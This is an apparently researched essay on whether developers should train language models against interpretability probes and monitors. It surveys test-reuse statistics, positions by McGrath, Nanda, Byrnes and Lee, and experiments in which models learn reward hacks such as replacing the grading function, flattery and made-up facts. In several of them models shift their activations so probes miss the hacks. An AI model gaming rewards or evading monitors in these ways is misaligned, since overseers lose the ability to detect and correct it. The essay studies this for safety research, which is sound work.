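MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test, but he puts up a poster that gives the sentence and promises a large prize for translating it. The prize gives people a reason to prepare, so the next passer-by looks up the translation.

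Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the test's likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90/10 = 9, so a pass raises them to 1 to 1. MacDermott accepts that reality may be worse. If only 1% of ideas work and the ratio is 2, a pass raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, which is about a 2% chance of alignment.

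Testing also can't supply an aligned model if none of the developer's ideas produces one. She can keep discarding models, but any that eventually passes will be misaligned. Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *AGI Ruin*, that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us would not let us build a stronger one that isn't.

### When training on a test could pay

A reply to MacDermott accepts Bayes' rule but argues that neither training on a test nor holding it out is always better. Training on a test can lower its likelihood ratio, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned before anyone tests them, and the two policies should be compared on the product of these quantities. The reply also gives several reasons why MacDermott's example may not be typical.

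Training won't necessarily produce a model that evades the test, even if one exists nearby, because the outcome also depends on the rest of the loss. If the ordinary loss is 10 units lower for the model that fails the test than for the one that evades it, a 1-unit penalty for failing will probably change little. If the ordinary loss is the same for both, that penalty could determine which one training produces.

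The reply also gives a reason to train on a test early, as *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* does. A capable model at the end of training might be able to fake a test that a weaker model could not, so training on the test early could produce more aligned models even if the test were useless by the end.

A company might throw away several training runs at, say, $10 billion each, but probably not a hundred. The reply suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work, then using the best method for the final run.

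Extending MacDermott's example to two tests makes the trade-off easier to see, though the following arithmetic is not his. Both tests have his pass rates, and misaligned models that pass one are no more likely than the rest to pass the other.

If the developer holds out both tests, 8.1 of the 10 aligned models pass both, and so do 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones. That makes 9 passes per 100 runs, or about one every 11 runs, and 90% of the models that pass are aligned.

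She could instead train on the first test and hold out only the second. Suppose every model then passes the first test because training has fixed some of the misaligned models and taught the rest to evade it. To reach 90% again, she needs half of the models to be aligned before the second test, so training must fix 40 of the 90 misaligned models, or about 44%. Then 45 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones pass the second test, and she needs only 2 runs per pass.

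Training on the first test may also damage the second. If 20% of the misaligned models that the second test would have caught now pass it, 14 misaligned models pass instead of 5. The share of passing models that are aligned falls to 76%, and training would have to fix about 71% of the misaligned models to bring it back to 90%.

| Use of the two tests | Aligned before the final check | Aligned among passes | Runs per pass |
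|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out both | 10% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one, fixing none | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on one, fixing 44% | 50% | 90% | 2 |
| Train on one, fixing 44%, with 20% slipping past the other | 50% | 76% | 1.7 |
| Train on one, fixing 71%, with 20% slipping past the other | 74% | 90% | 1.4 |

If the second test stays intact, the first test's likelihood ratio determines the break-even point. Giving up a test with a ratio of 9 divides the final odds by 9, so training on it has to multiply the starting odds by 9 to compensate. For a weak test with a ratio of 2, training only has to double the odds, which means fixing about 9% of the misaligned models. Nanda's doubts about current lie detectors matter because the weaker a test is, the less training on it has to achieve to justify giving it up.

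The choice also depends on how many training runs the developer can afford. If she can afford only two and holds out both tests, she has a 17% chance of getting a model that passes. If she trains on one of the tests and this fixes 44% of the misaligned models, the chance is 75%. If she can afford only one run and will release the model regardless of the test results, holding out both tests gives a 10% chance that the model is aligned. Training that fixed 20% of the misaligned models would raise this to 28%.

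She can't observe how many models training has fixed. In the 44% case, the pass rate on the second test rises from 18% to 50%. But she would see almost the same rise if training fixed nothing and 40% of the misaligned models that the second test would have caught now passed it. Only 18% of the models that passed would then be aligned. To tell the two cases apart, she would need another test that training had not affected.

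The arithmetic also relies on the simplifying assumptions that alignment is all or nothing, that training on a test never harms a model that was already aligned, and that the two tests are independent. If the tests had exactly the same blind spots, holding out both would give 50% instead of 90%.

The training ideas also have to be independent, which is doubtful when one research community thinks of all of them. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, which still averages 10%. If the first model passes both tests, it has a 90% chance of being aligned. If 19 models fail and the twentieth passes, its chance is only about 36%, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

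### How a reused test wears out

The developer in MacDermott's argument picks each new idea at random, regardless of how the last one did. He acknowledges that real developers use their test results to decide what to try next, but says that in practice this causes much less overfitting than training on the test does.

Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* how reusing a test weakens it. A score on held-out data is a fair estimate of a model's true performance only if the model is independent of those data. Once a team changes its model because of the score, it no longer is. In machine learning competitions, teams repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same hidden data, and their public scores may keep improving after their true performance has stopped improving.

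A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the error can be. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps only the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and by more than a small threshold. She then lets the 500 strongest vote on the label.

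The resulting classifier scores over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data. Each chosen attribute has a chance correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, which is almost useless alone. But the analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the held-out set, and the small correlations of the 500 she kept add up.

Dwork and colleagues also derive a general bound. Suppose that a test would mislead developers about any model chosen in advance with probability β. If they have already received k bits of answers from the test, those answers could have led them to as many as 2^k different models. The chance that the test misleads them about the model they actually build is therefore at most

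2^k × β

If β is one in a million, ten pass-or-fail answers raise the limit to about 0.1%. After 20 answers the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and a team that isn't trying to beat its own test would probably do much better.

The bound helps explain why Amodei thinks consulting a test leaks information much more slowly than training on it. Ten pass-or-fail results contain at most ten bits. A reinforcement learning run that includes a probe's score in the reward uses a new score for every attempt, and may make millions of attempts. Backpropagation through the probe gives even more detail, because it shows how to change each activation.

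Statisticians can keep a held-out set useful for longer by limiting what analysts learn from it. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

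According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a set of n examples can support grows exponentially with n if analysts choose all the questions in advance, but only in proportion to n if they choose each question after seeing earlier answers. With the reusable holdout, the number grows as the square of n.

A second algorithm, SparseValidate, is closer to an alignment test because it answers yes-or-no questions. It stops after a set number of failures. With a limit of two failures, the first 19 answers can form only 191 different records, compared with 524,288 without a limit. If β is again one in a million, the bound for the twentieth model is about 0.02% instead of 52%.

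An AI company could borrow some of this by having the people who run the alignment test tell the training team only whether a model passed, and decide in advance how many failures to report. However, SparseValidate works well when most checks succeed. In the example with two held-out tests, about ten models fail for each one that passes, so a company that set a limit of two failures would have about an 83% chance of reaching it before any model passed. Withholding the failed prompts also makes it harder for the training team to learn what went wrong.

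Statistical guarantees for held-out tests cover errors from chance. They assume that the held-out examples are a random sample of the cases that matter, so a larger sample makes the test more accurate. But a linear probe that can't detect a nonlinear pattern will miss it however large the sample is.

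## Positions that allow it under conditions

Most people in this debate would let developers train on a model's internals under some condition, but don't want the method used in frontier models immediately. Depending on the author, the condition concerns which tests remain afterwards, which behaviour developers train, how the system is built, or when the training happens.

### A solution to the train/test problem

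Soon after Goodfire's essay appeared, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that the company would probably make interpretability harder, because it planned to train against the available measurements. McGrath replied that in a risky setting such as a frontier training run, he would endorse such methods only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". He later added that a method would also have to work, and that there should be strong theoretical reasons to expect it to keep working.

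Habryka called this a substantial update, because he had expected Goodfire to offer the methods to frontier companies almost immediately. He agreed that using some tools for training and others for testing might help, and he supported research to measure the effects. He doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do that research, partly because of its commercial focus.

McGrath did not say what would count as a strong solution, but the earlier example with two tests gives a rough idea. When training on the first test fixed 44% of the misaligned models, 90% of the models that passed the second test were aligned. That share stays above 85% only if no more than about 6.5% of the misaligned models that the second test used to catch pass it after training.

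To check this, she could plant bad motives in small models, put the models through the same training, and run the second test on those that still misbehave when she triggers the planted motive. If it catches 45 out of 45, she can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6.5% of such models. She would still have to assume that the result carries over to motives that arise by accident in a large model.

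Another comment in the exchange points to a tension in McGrath's position. He wants to replace guess-and-check, but evaluating a model only after training gives a developer some assurance that training did not optimise its internals to look good. The commenter considers this one of the best assurances available. A strong solution would probably have to keep guess-and-check for at least some properties and exclude them from McGrath's closed loop.

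### Research now, and uses that shape generalisation

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says he doesn't know whether these methods would be good for frontier training. His position depends on unanswered questions, such as whether training against a probe also breaks other kinds of tool, and how much harder a probe is to break without gradients through it. He wants researchers to find out now, and expects that even a project aimed purely at capabilities would teach them something about safety.

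He thinks the methods will work best for shaping generalisation, meaning influencing which of several possible lessons a model takes from the same data. He reasons that gradient descent tends to take the easiest available route. If a model can do well on a task only by breaking the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust, but if the model could learn an acceptable lesson instead, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that lesson is to learn.

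Some models became malicious in general after training on bad code. Suppose, in invented units, that the weights have to move 1 unit for a model to become malicious in general, 3 units for it to write bad code only in this setting, and 5 units to break an intervention against general malice. Ordinary training makes the model malicious in general because that requires the smallest change. With the intervention in place, the narrow lesson requires less change than breaking the intervention, so the model learns to write bad code and little else. If the data left no narrow lesson to learn, training would break the intervention. Nobody can tell in advance how far a model's weights would have to move in each case, though Nanda says his own experiments with removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning suggest the approach somewhat works.

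He worries less about using interpretability tools to train narrow capabilities. For example, he sees little harm in training a model to write code without overusing try-except statements (which catch errors and can hide them), or to adapt better to a user's language and culture. He guesses that this would damage auditing tools less than training for safety would. In the coding example, anyone can also check the result independently by counting the try-except statements.

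Other uses are harder to classify. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both a safety use and a capability use, and thinks this use might make it harder to detect deception in general. Adapting to a user's culture also involves representing what that user wants to hear, an ability McGrath found hard to separate from flattery.

The main risk of doing the research now is that companies will adopt whatever works before anyone has answered Nanda's questions. He considers this unlikely in the near future, because changing a frontier company's training software would be so painful that only large gains would justify it. A commenter asked why a company couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward in post-training. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", since a company could run the finished text through the model again to read its activations. Someone replied that the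 work would take a few days at most. The difficulty of the engineering is therefore a better safeguard against the methods that worry Nanda more, such as refitting the probe every hundred steps, than against simple probe rewards.

Another comment points out that companies have long trained on something similar without any obvious harm to interpretability. Reward models, which score answers for reinforcement learning, have often been language models with a linear function on the last layer, much like a probe. But a reward model normally reads its own activations, not those of the model in training, so the comparison supports probes on a frozen copy better than probes on the model itself.

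### A reward that cannot rewrite beliefs

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks that straightforwardly training them on interpretability readings is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he defends a version of this training for a different kind of system, on the condition that a reward read from the system's beliefs must not update those beliefs.

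Byrnes takes the idea from human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He infers that the brain's innate reward system can respond to particular activations in a learned model of the world, and so already uses a form of interpretability in training.

According to Byrnes, this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change to improve predictions, while desires change in response to reward. In his simplified model, desires are a linear formula that scores a thought or plan:

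value of a plan = v · b

Here b is the list of activations that represents the plan in the belief part, and v is the list of weights in the desire part.

Suppose a coding system worked this way and had an activation representing the belief "this function only copies the expected outputs". When the system evaluates a plan to hardcode those outputs, the activation is 1, and a probe converts it into a reward of −1. If each update moves the plan's value halfway towards the reward, the value goes from 0 to −0.5, then to −0.75, approaching −1. The system learns to avoid hardcoding. The activation stays at 1 because the belief is accurate and only prediction errors can change it. In an ordinary network with the probe's score in its loss, training could lower the activation instead.

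The tool that reads the beliefs could be a probe, and Byrnes says it could even be a team of researchers who pause the model and study its activations for a week before giving a score. His argument concerns only where the resulting update goes.

He first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the tool's accuracy. On 13 February 2026, he added in a footnote that this was oversimplified. The belief part might already contain two deceptive plans, only one of which the probe detects. Prediction training would not push the system towards the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it, the plan would earn a reward and the system would repeat it more often.

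A small calculation shows why it matters whether the undetected plan already exists. Suppose each round of learning multiplies a plan's weight by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its average reward. Detected hardcoding gets a reward of 0, undetected hardcoding gets 1, and honest coding gets 0.5 because it solves fewer tasks. If detected hardcoding and honest coding each start with a weight of 49.5 and undetected hardcoding starts with 1, undetected hardcoding has more than half of the total weight after eight rounds, but if it starts at 0, it stays there.

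Byrnes adds that a plan partway towards the undetected plan might earn part of the reward, so the system could get there in steps. He still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, because the reward cannot directly rearrange what the belief part has learned.

Human behaviour gives reason for doubt as well as hope. Byrnes notes that social instincts that look reliably kind in theory are much less reliable in practice. One commenter asked whether compassion persists simply because understanding other people's feelings accurately is useful for so many other things. Byrnes replied that this usefulness preserves the belief but not its connection to the reward. A person can understand that someone is suffering without having the usual reaction. Similarly, an AI system would still have an accurate belief, but the probe would no longer detect it.

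Language models lack the separation this proposal needs. Pretraining trains a single set of weights to predict text, and those weights shape both what the model represents about the world and what it tends to do. Reinforcement learning then usually updates the same weights, so a reward based on the model's representation of hardcoding can change that representation. One commenter suggests using gradient routing to update only the weights responsible for desires, but adds that such weights may not exist.

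*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four ways of training on a probe by how much they reduce misbehaviour relative to the damage they do to the probe. Byrnes's separation ranks first, followed by a probe on a frozen copy, a probe's score used as a reward, and gradients through the probe. But the paper predicts that the separation will be quite hard to achieve in any model that goes through pretraining and then post-training.

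### Once a test is nearly spent

Other conditions concern timing. A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with the view that every detector works as a held-out test for only a limited time. According to the commenter, a test stops being useful once models do as well on it as they would if they had trained on it, because they have already learned all the tricks that generalise to it. Developers then lose almost nothing by training against it.

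This argument is right about what would be lost by training on a spent test, but the training may also do little to improve alignment. Suppose 90% of aligned models and 82% of misaligned ones now pass. If 10% of models are aligned, keeping only those that pass would raise that share to 10.9%. Rewarding models for passing would favour misaligned models almost as much as aligned ones. Training on the old test could also make newer tests that work in a similar way less reliable, and the developer would need one of those newer tests to discover that the old one was spent.

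*Should you train against the monitor?* argues that when to train against monitors depends on a company's overall approach to safety. If safety comes mostly from monitoring models, the company should protect its monitors. If people have already handed important decisions to AI systems, monitoring adds nothing and the company may as well train against the monitor. The author expects safety to shift from monitoring to alignment during the most critical period of AI development, and would slowly start training against monitors as that shift happens. For a single deployed model, the author gives about a 35% "yes" to training against the monitor, but stresses that this is not a robust opinion.

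A company needs evidence before it relies on its models' alignment, and much of that evidence may come from the monitors. Training against the monitors early would weaken the case for relying on alignment. This condition therefore makes most sense if the company has some other reason to trust its models.

### After capability training has ended

Knight Lee proposes a stricter order, in which developers finish training a model's capabilities, keep a copy, and only then train on interpretability tools, with no capability training afterwards.

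Lee compares this to a robot that measures anger from activity in one region of the human brain and removes the angriest half of the population. Doing this once makes people less angry. But if the robot keeps doing it while humans continue to evolve, anger moves to another region, and people end up as angry as before but harder for the robot to read.

The earlier example of 1,000 coding attempts shows the same effect. Removing the attempts the probe caught leaves hardcoding in about 5% of the rest. If capability training then resumes and makes hardcoding common again, it will probably reinforce the kind the probe missed, and the probe will catch very little of it. Lee thinks companies already make this mistake when they train a model to sound harmless and honest and then use reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities.

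Under this proposal, a company would evaluate the earlier copy and trust the final model no more than that copy. It would make both versions equally available, and might use them side by side for high-stakes work such as automated alignment research. Lee argues that the final model is unlikely to have worse intentions than the earlier one, so it might hinder the earlier one if that model tried to do harm. But the plan works only if the company shuts down both models when it catches the earlier one misbehaving, and Lee doubts that a company would do this.

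Comparing the proposal to a single round of selection also makes it look better than it is, because reinforcement learning updates a model many times, and after every update the model produces new attempts for the probe to select from. Ending capability training removes the main pressure to bring hardcoding back, but a long final phase could still reinforce whatever evades the probe.

Capability training may also have no clear end. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses Byrnes's view that superintelligent systems will need to keep learning without a fixed limit, which will gradually weaken the good character that early training gave them. The essay's author would repeat alignment training throughout this learning. If the alignment training used internal detectors, it would break Lee's rule.

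### When honest answers can earn the reward

In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of its Silico platform and showed that Silico could reproduce the company's method of using probes to reward true claims. People on Twitter quickly accused Goodfire of building "the most forbidden technique." A researcher at Aether, an AI safety research group, reviewed the experiments in response and argued that the technique is not always forbidden.

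The review takes its limit on such training from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. Under this limit, developers can train on some measures of alignment, including internal ones, as long as they hold out others and don't train on those or anything remotely similar. The review interprets this to mean that the held-out measures must be uncorrelated with the ones used in training.

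The review also finds that some kinds of training are safer than others. When a probe's score is used only as a reward, the model should evade the probe mostly by writing misleading text, which people can read. Strong penalties for a high probe score and for moving far from the starting model make honest behaviour more likely. Honesty is also easier on tasks where the model can earn the reward by stating what it knows and otherwise admitting ignorance. In one experiment the review discusses, by contrast, researchers rewarded a model for producing the content that the probe detected, so it could succeed only by evading the probe.

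Contrary to the usual advice, the review considers probes safer to train against than chain-of-thought monitors. Schoen wanted to protect activations because developers have nothing further upstream to inspect, but the review argues that developers can fit new probes at other layers or on other data. If training moves a computation out of the chain of thought, however, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought will find it. People can also read a chain of thought directly, unlike raw activations, so they lose more if it becomes misleading.

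This argument assumes that damage to one probe leaves others working. The review warns that detectors can be correlated, either by missing the same misbehaviour or by getting worse together when developers train against one of them. It says that this correlation is not straightforward to measure and that Aether is still studying it. A developer following the rule today would therefore have to guess whether her remaining tests were independent enough. The review also accepts that a probe penalty might encourage hidden activations when honest solutions are very hard to find, which could well be true of the hardest tasks in a frontier run.

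The review is more permissive than McGrath, who wants the train/test problem solved before any frontier use. It would let developers judge each use by its task, its training method and the tests they have kept out of training. It is also more specific than Nanda's call for research, since it names circumstances in which existing experiments already support training on internals.

The table sets out what developers would need in order to meet each condition.

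| Proponent | Condition | What it would require in practice |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath | A strong solution to the train/test problem, plus reasons to expect the method to keep working | A second test with a measured error rate on models that have been through the same training |
| Nanda | Research before frontier use, with a preference for shaping generalisation and less worry about narrow capabilities | Experiments on which tools the training breaks, and data that leave the model an acceptable lesson to learn |
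| Byrnes | A reward read from beliefs must not update those beliefs | A system that stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, and checks for undetected plans that arise by chance |
| Bradley, as a commenter reports his view | The detector has almost no value left as a held-out test | A record of how well the detector still separates good models from bad ones, and a newer test that works differently |
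| *Should you train against the monitor?* | Safety rests more on alignment than on monitoring | Evidence of alignment that does not come from the monitor |
| Lee | Capability training has ended | No further capability training, and an earlier version that the company keeps, evaluates and makes available |
| The July 2026 review | Uncorrelated tests remain, and the training favours honest behaviour | A way to measure correlation between detectors, strong penalties, and tasks with an achievable honest solution |

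## Does training against a probe change the behaviour or hide it?

Critics of training on internals expect a probe penalty to hide too much unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. Many who would allow such training think the outcome depends on whether the probe's score is used in the loss or only in the reward. A few experiments on small models have tested this.

### Lowering the score without changing the code

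*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* raises the objection that, when the score is in the loss, gradient descent can rotate a representation more easily than it can unlearn a behaviour. In the earlier two-activation example, the score was twice the first activation, minus the second, minus 2.5. Hardcoded attempts averaged (3, 1) and scored 2.5, and honest ones averaged (1, 2) and scored −2.5. Suppose the layers before the probe swap the two activations and the layers after it swap them back. The model still writes the same code, but its hardcoded attempts now reach the probe as (1, 3) and score −3.5, and its honest ones reach it as (2, 1) and score 0.5. The probe therefore flags the honest code and passes the hardcoded code.

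Training wouldn't have to go that far. Moving the hardcoded average from (3, 1) to (1.6, 1.7) already brings its score to −1, where the penalty described earlier is zero. A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* describes the general version of the swap. If you transform everything that writes to a model's activations and undo the transformation in everything that reads them, you can rotate the features as far as you like without changing the model's outputs.

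Reinforcement learning treats such a rotation differently, and the mathematics shows why. Let r be an attempt's ordinary reward, s its probe score, λ the size of the penalty and p the probability that the model writes that attempt, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the weights. The full gradient of the average penalised reward is

average of (r − λs) × ∇log p − λ × average of ∇s

The first term makes attempts with a high penalised reward more likely. The second lowers the score of attempts without changing their text. Fel and colleagues describe this split in words. A developer who uses the score only as a reward keeps the first term and drops the second. The swap does not change the probability of any attempt, so ∇log p is zero in that direction and only the second term pushes the weights towards it.

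This result is exact, but it covers only weight changes that leave the text unchanged. Most weight changes that make an attempt more likely also change its activations, and the first term does not prevent this from lowering the score. If an internal state helps produce hardcoding that the probe misses, reinforcing that hardcoding can also strengthen the state.

The post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* takes this worry further. It disputes a claim it attributes to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, that a probe used only in the reward adds no pressure to obfuscate activations. The post argues that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things without a usable gradient, so it can reach the same undetected lie, only more slowly. According to the post, this should happen even if only 1 attempt in 10,000 is a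 lie that the probe misses, because reinforcement learning already turns successes about that rare into dependable skills. The post describes that rate as absurdly optimistic.

The commenter answers that the two routes fail in different ways, because only gradients through the probe push directly on the activations behind a given text. The commenter is right about where the direct pressure falls, and the post's claim that a missed lie earns a reward on either route is also correct. How quickly missed lies spread depends on how common they are and what they compete with.

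### Selection among attempts

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues for the reward route on the grounds that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already shows. If the probe is accurate, the attempts left to reinforce should be mostly honest, as in the earlier example of 1,000 coding attempts. The essay adds that honesty and evasion must be about equally easy to learn. In its own example, the probe flags 16 of 32 attempts as reward hacks.

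The essay gives no miss rate, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on a probe that misses one hack in 16 and training that rewards every honest solution and every missed hack equally.

| Honest solutions among 32 attempts | Hacks | Missed hacks | Honest solutions per missed hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 31 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

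The argument works very well in the first row and fails in the last. Missed hacks and honest solutions are equally common when honest solutions make up m/(1 + m) of the attempts, where m is the share of hacks the probe misses. This break-even share is about 6% here, but 23% for a probe that misses 30% of hacks.

These averages can also hide trouble on the hardest problems. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each problem several times and rates each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If a share q of the group succeeds and the rest fail, each success is rated √((1 − q)/q). That is 1 when 8 of 16 attempts succeed and about 3.9 when only one does. So if the model can't solve a problem honestly and the probe misses a single hack, that hack is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as a success in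 an evenly split group, and the group contains no honest solution to reinforce instead.

The table also shows only the start of training. What happens next depends on whether the missed hacks have something in common. If the probe misses one hack in 16 at random, the model cannot learn to produce the missed ones. Hacking then earns the full reward only one time in 16, so training should usually favour honest coding. If the probe always misses the same kind of hack, that kind earns the full reward every time and can become more common while the others disappear. The probe can have the same accuracy before training in either case.

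### A reward-hacking probe as a penalty

The essay cites *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained the model on 992 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, giving 3.5 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted one. They left a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that graded it. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. Without any intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models used it on 79% of test problems.

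The team then fitted a linear probe to the untrained model's activations on hacked and honest solutions, and set its threshold to flag about 5% of the honest ones. During training, each flagged attempt lost 3 points, and no gradient passed through the probe. The trained models hacked 0% of the time in all three runs. No run produced more than three hacks during training, out of roughly 51,000 attempts.

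This result supports the selection argument about as strongly as any could, and is better than the probe's accuracy would suggest. The probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, which the team made by flipping a random tenth of the true labels, did worse. One of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The team suggested that the probe may have detected something that comes before a hack, but did not establish this. With only three runs of each kind, a single unlucky run could also explain the difference.

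The failed run does illustrate how large a penalty has to be. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves hacking with an average reward of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is less than a correct solution earns but more than a wrong one does, so training still favours the hack on a problem the model can't solve. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 reduces the average to −0.1. In general, the penalty must exceed 3 divided by the share of hacks that the monitor catches. But a bigger penalty also takes more points from honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

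The team also tried screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update instead of penalising them. In one of the three runs with the probe, the model still learned to hack. Screening had removed more than half of the attempts by then, so the few hacks it missed made up much of what remained.

### More runs and a more general probe

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the same coding task with ten runs per setting and twice as many steps. Their results were much less encouraging: with a probe penalty, the model still learned to hack in most runs, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. Using a large language model as a judge also gave limited protection.

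The team trained the 2025 probe on examples of hacking on this kind of task, including this loophole. For the main probe in the 2026 study, the team used other datasets it considered relevant, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know what hack to expect. The newer probe also had a different design, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

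To find out whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with simulated ones that made random errors and were right 90% or 70% of the time. The simulated monitors matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, which fits the distinction between random and systematic misses. They calculate that when the model solves about 35% of problems, hacking earns an average reward of 0.8 under a 90% accurate monitor with random errors, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. By the same scoring, a kind of hack that a real monitor always misses earns 3.5.

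The result of this calculation also depends on how difficult the problems are. The untrained model starts at a success rate of 20%, and at that rate an honest attempt earns an average of 0.8 after false alarms, the same as hacking. Wong and colleagues also trained on easier sets of problems, with and without the monitors. All unmonitored runs on the standard problems learned to hack. On a set where the untrained model solved 49% of problems, 60% of unmonitored runs did, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Monitored runs also hacked less on easier problems. The selection argument predicts this, because training has more honest solutions to reinforce when the problems are easier.

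The lessons from the coding task also applied to two other tasks, though unevenly. In a medical chat task, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong self-diagnosis. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce the resulting flattery. The team then lowered the probe's threshold, added easier questions and excluded flagged answers from the update. Together, these changes cut the rate of flattery by 22 percentage points, matching a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only about 1 point.

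In the third task, which rewarded detailed biographies, the model learned to make up facts, and the same changes reduced this by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of bad answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. In the simple example above, a 70% miss rate means that honest answers would need to make up about 41% of attempts just to equal the number of dishonest answers the probe missed.

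### Whether the activations move as well

The results so far concern behaviour, but a penalty could also make the probe less reliable by shifting the model's activations. This worries people who want to keep probes for testing. To measure the effect, Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the original model and the trained one and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference "representation drift". A negative value means the probe gives the text a lower suspicion score on the trained model's activations than on the original model's.

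In the runs with the general probe, the average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model first learned hacks that the probe would have missed even when reading the untrained model's activations. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the final model would find both effects and could easily conclude that shifting activations had caused the probe's failure from the start.

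This contradicts the stronger claim that a probe used only in the reward will not change the activations. Wong and colleagues say that their result differs from *The Obfuscation Atlas* on this point. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a more reassuring study, in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable after its score was used in training, so long as no gradient passed through the probe. Under the selection argument, honesty should grow faster than evasion when honest attempts are common. That argument survives, because the activations in these runs changed after honest attempts had become rare.

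Some of the movement might be unrelated to the penalty. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites a study in which training with GRPO rotated the direction a probe needed, but a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the original had been. An old probe can therefore lose accuracy in a model that was never trained against it. But a further test by Wong and colleagues makes it unlikely that such drift explains all of the movement.

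For this test, the team trained a probe on hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs. They repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, using the same random seeds (numbers that fix the order of the training data, among other things), and added seven runs with new seeds. The penalty suppressed hacking in both groups. The drift was zero in the repeated runs and −0.32 in the new ones, at least as large as in the runs where the general probe had failed.

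Training against a probe can therefore both change the behaviour and hide it. In the new runs, the model mostly gave up the hack, but its activations also shifted in a way that made the probe less sensitive. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would call this a complete success. The 2025 experiment did not compare the two sets of activations, so it could have missed the same shift. The probe may not account for all of the drop in hacking, because the team ran this test on somewhat easier problems, which reduce hacking even without a probe.

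The size of the penalty affects both outcomes. Across the settings in the study, hacking was less common when the penalty was a larger part of the early reward, with a correlation of −0.65. Light penalties did not stop it at all. Larger penalties also went with more drift, though this correlation was much weaker, at −0.24. With the heaviest penalty, which also rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers. Similarly, studies designed to defeat monitors show that models can learn evasion when the reward depends mainly on it.

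Screening with a probe prevented the drift completely. Flagged attempts have no effect on the update, so they don't train the model to lower its probe score. Models trained with screening could still learn hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. A developer who wants to use the probe as a test later might accept that, but one who mainly wants to stop the hacking would probably prefer a penalty.

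### When lying pays more than honesty

In the coding task, a hack earns no more reward than a correct solution. Cundy and Gleave (2025) set up a harder case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the first of two FAR.AI studies on the subject. In their setup, a successful lie earns more reward than a truthful answer.

The experiment imitates a company with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie when nobody has pointed it out, and expensive labellers, who recognise it. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers review. The dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts those facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and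 the lie denies it.

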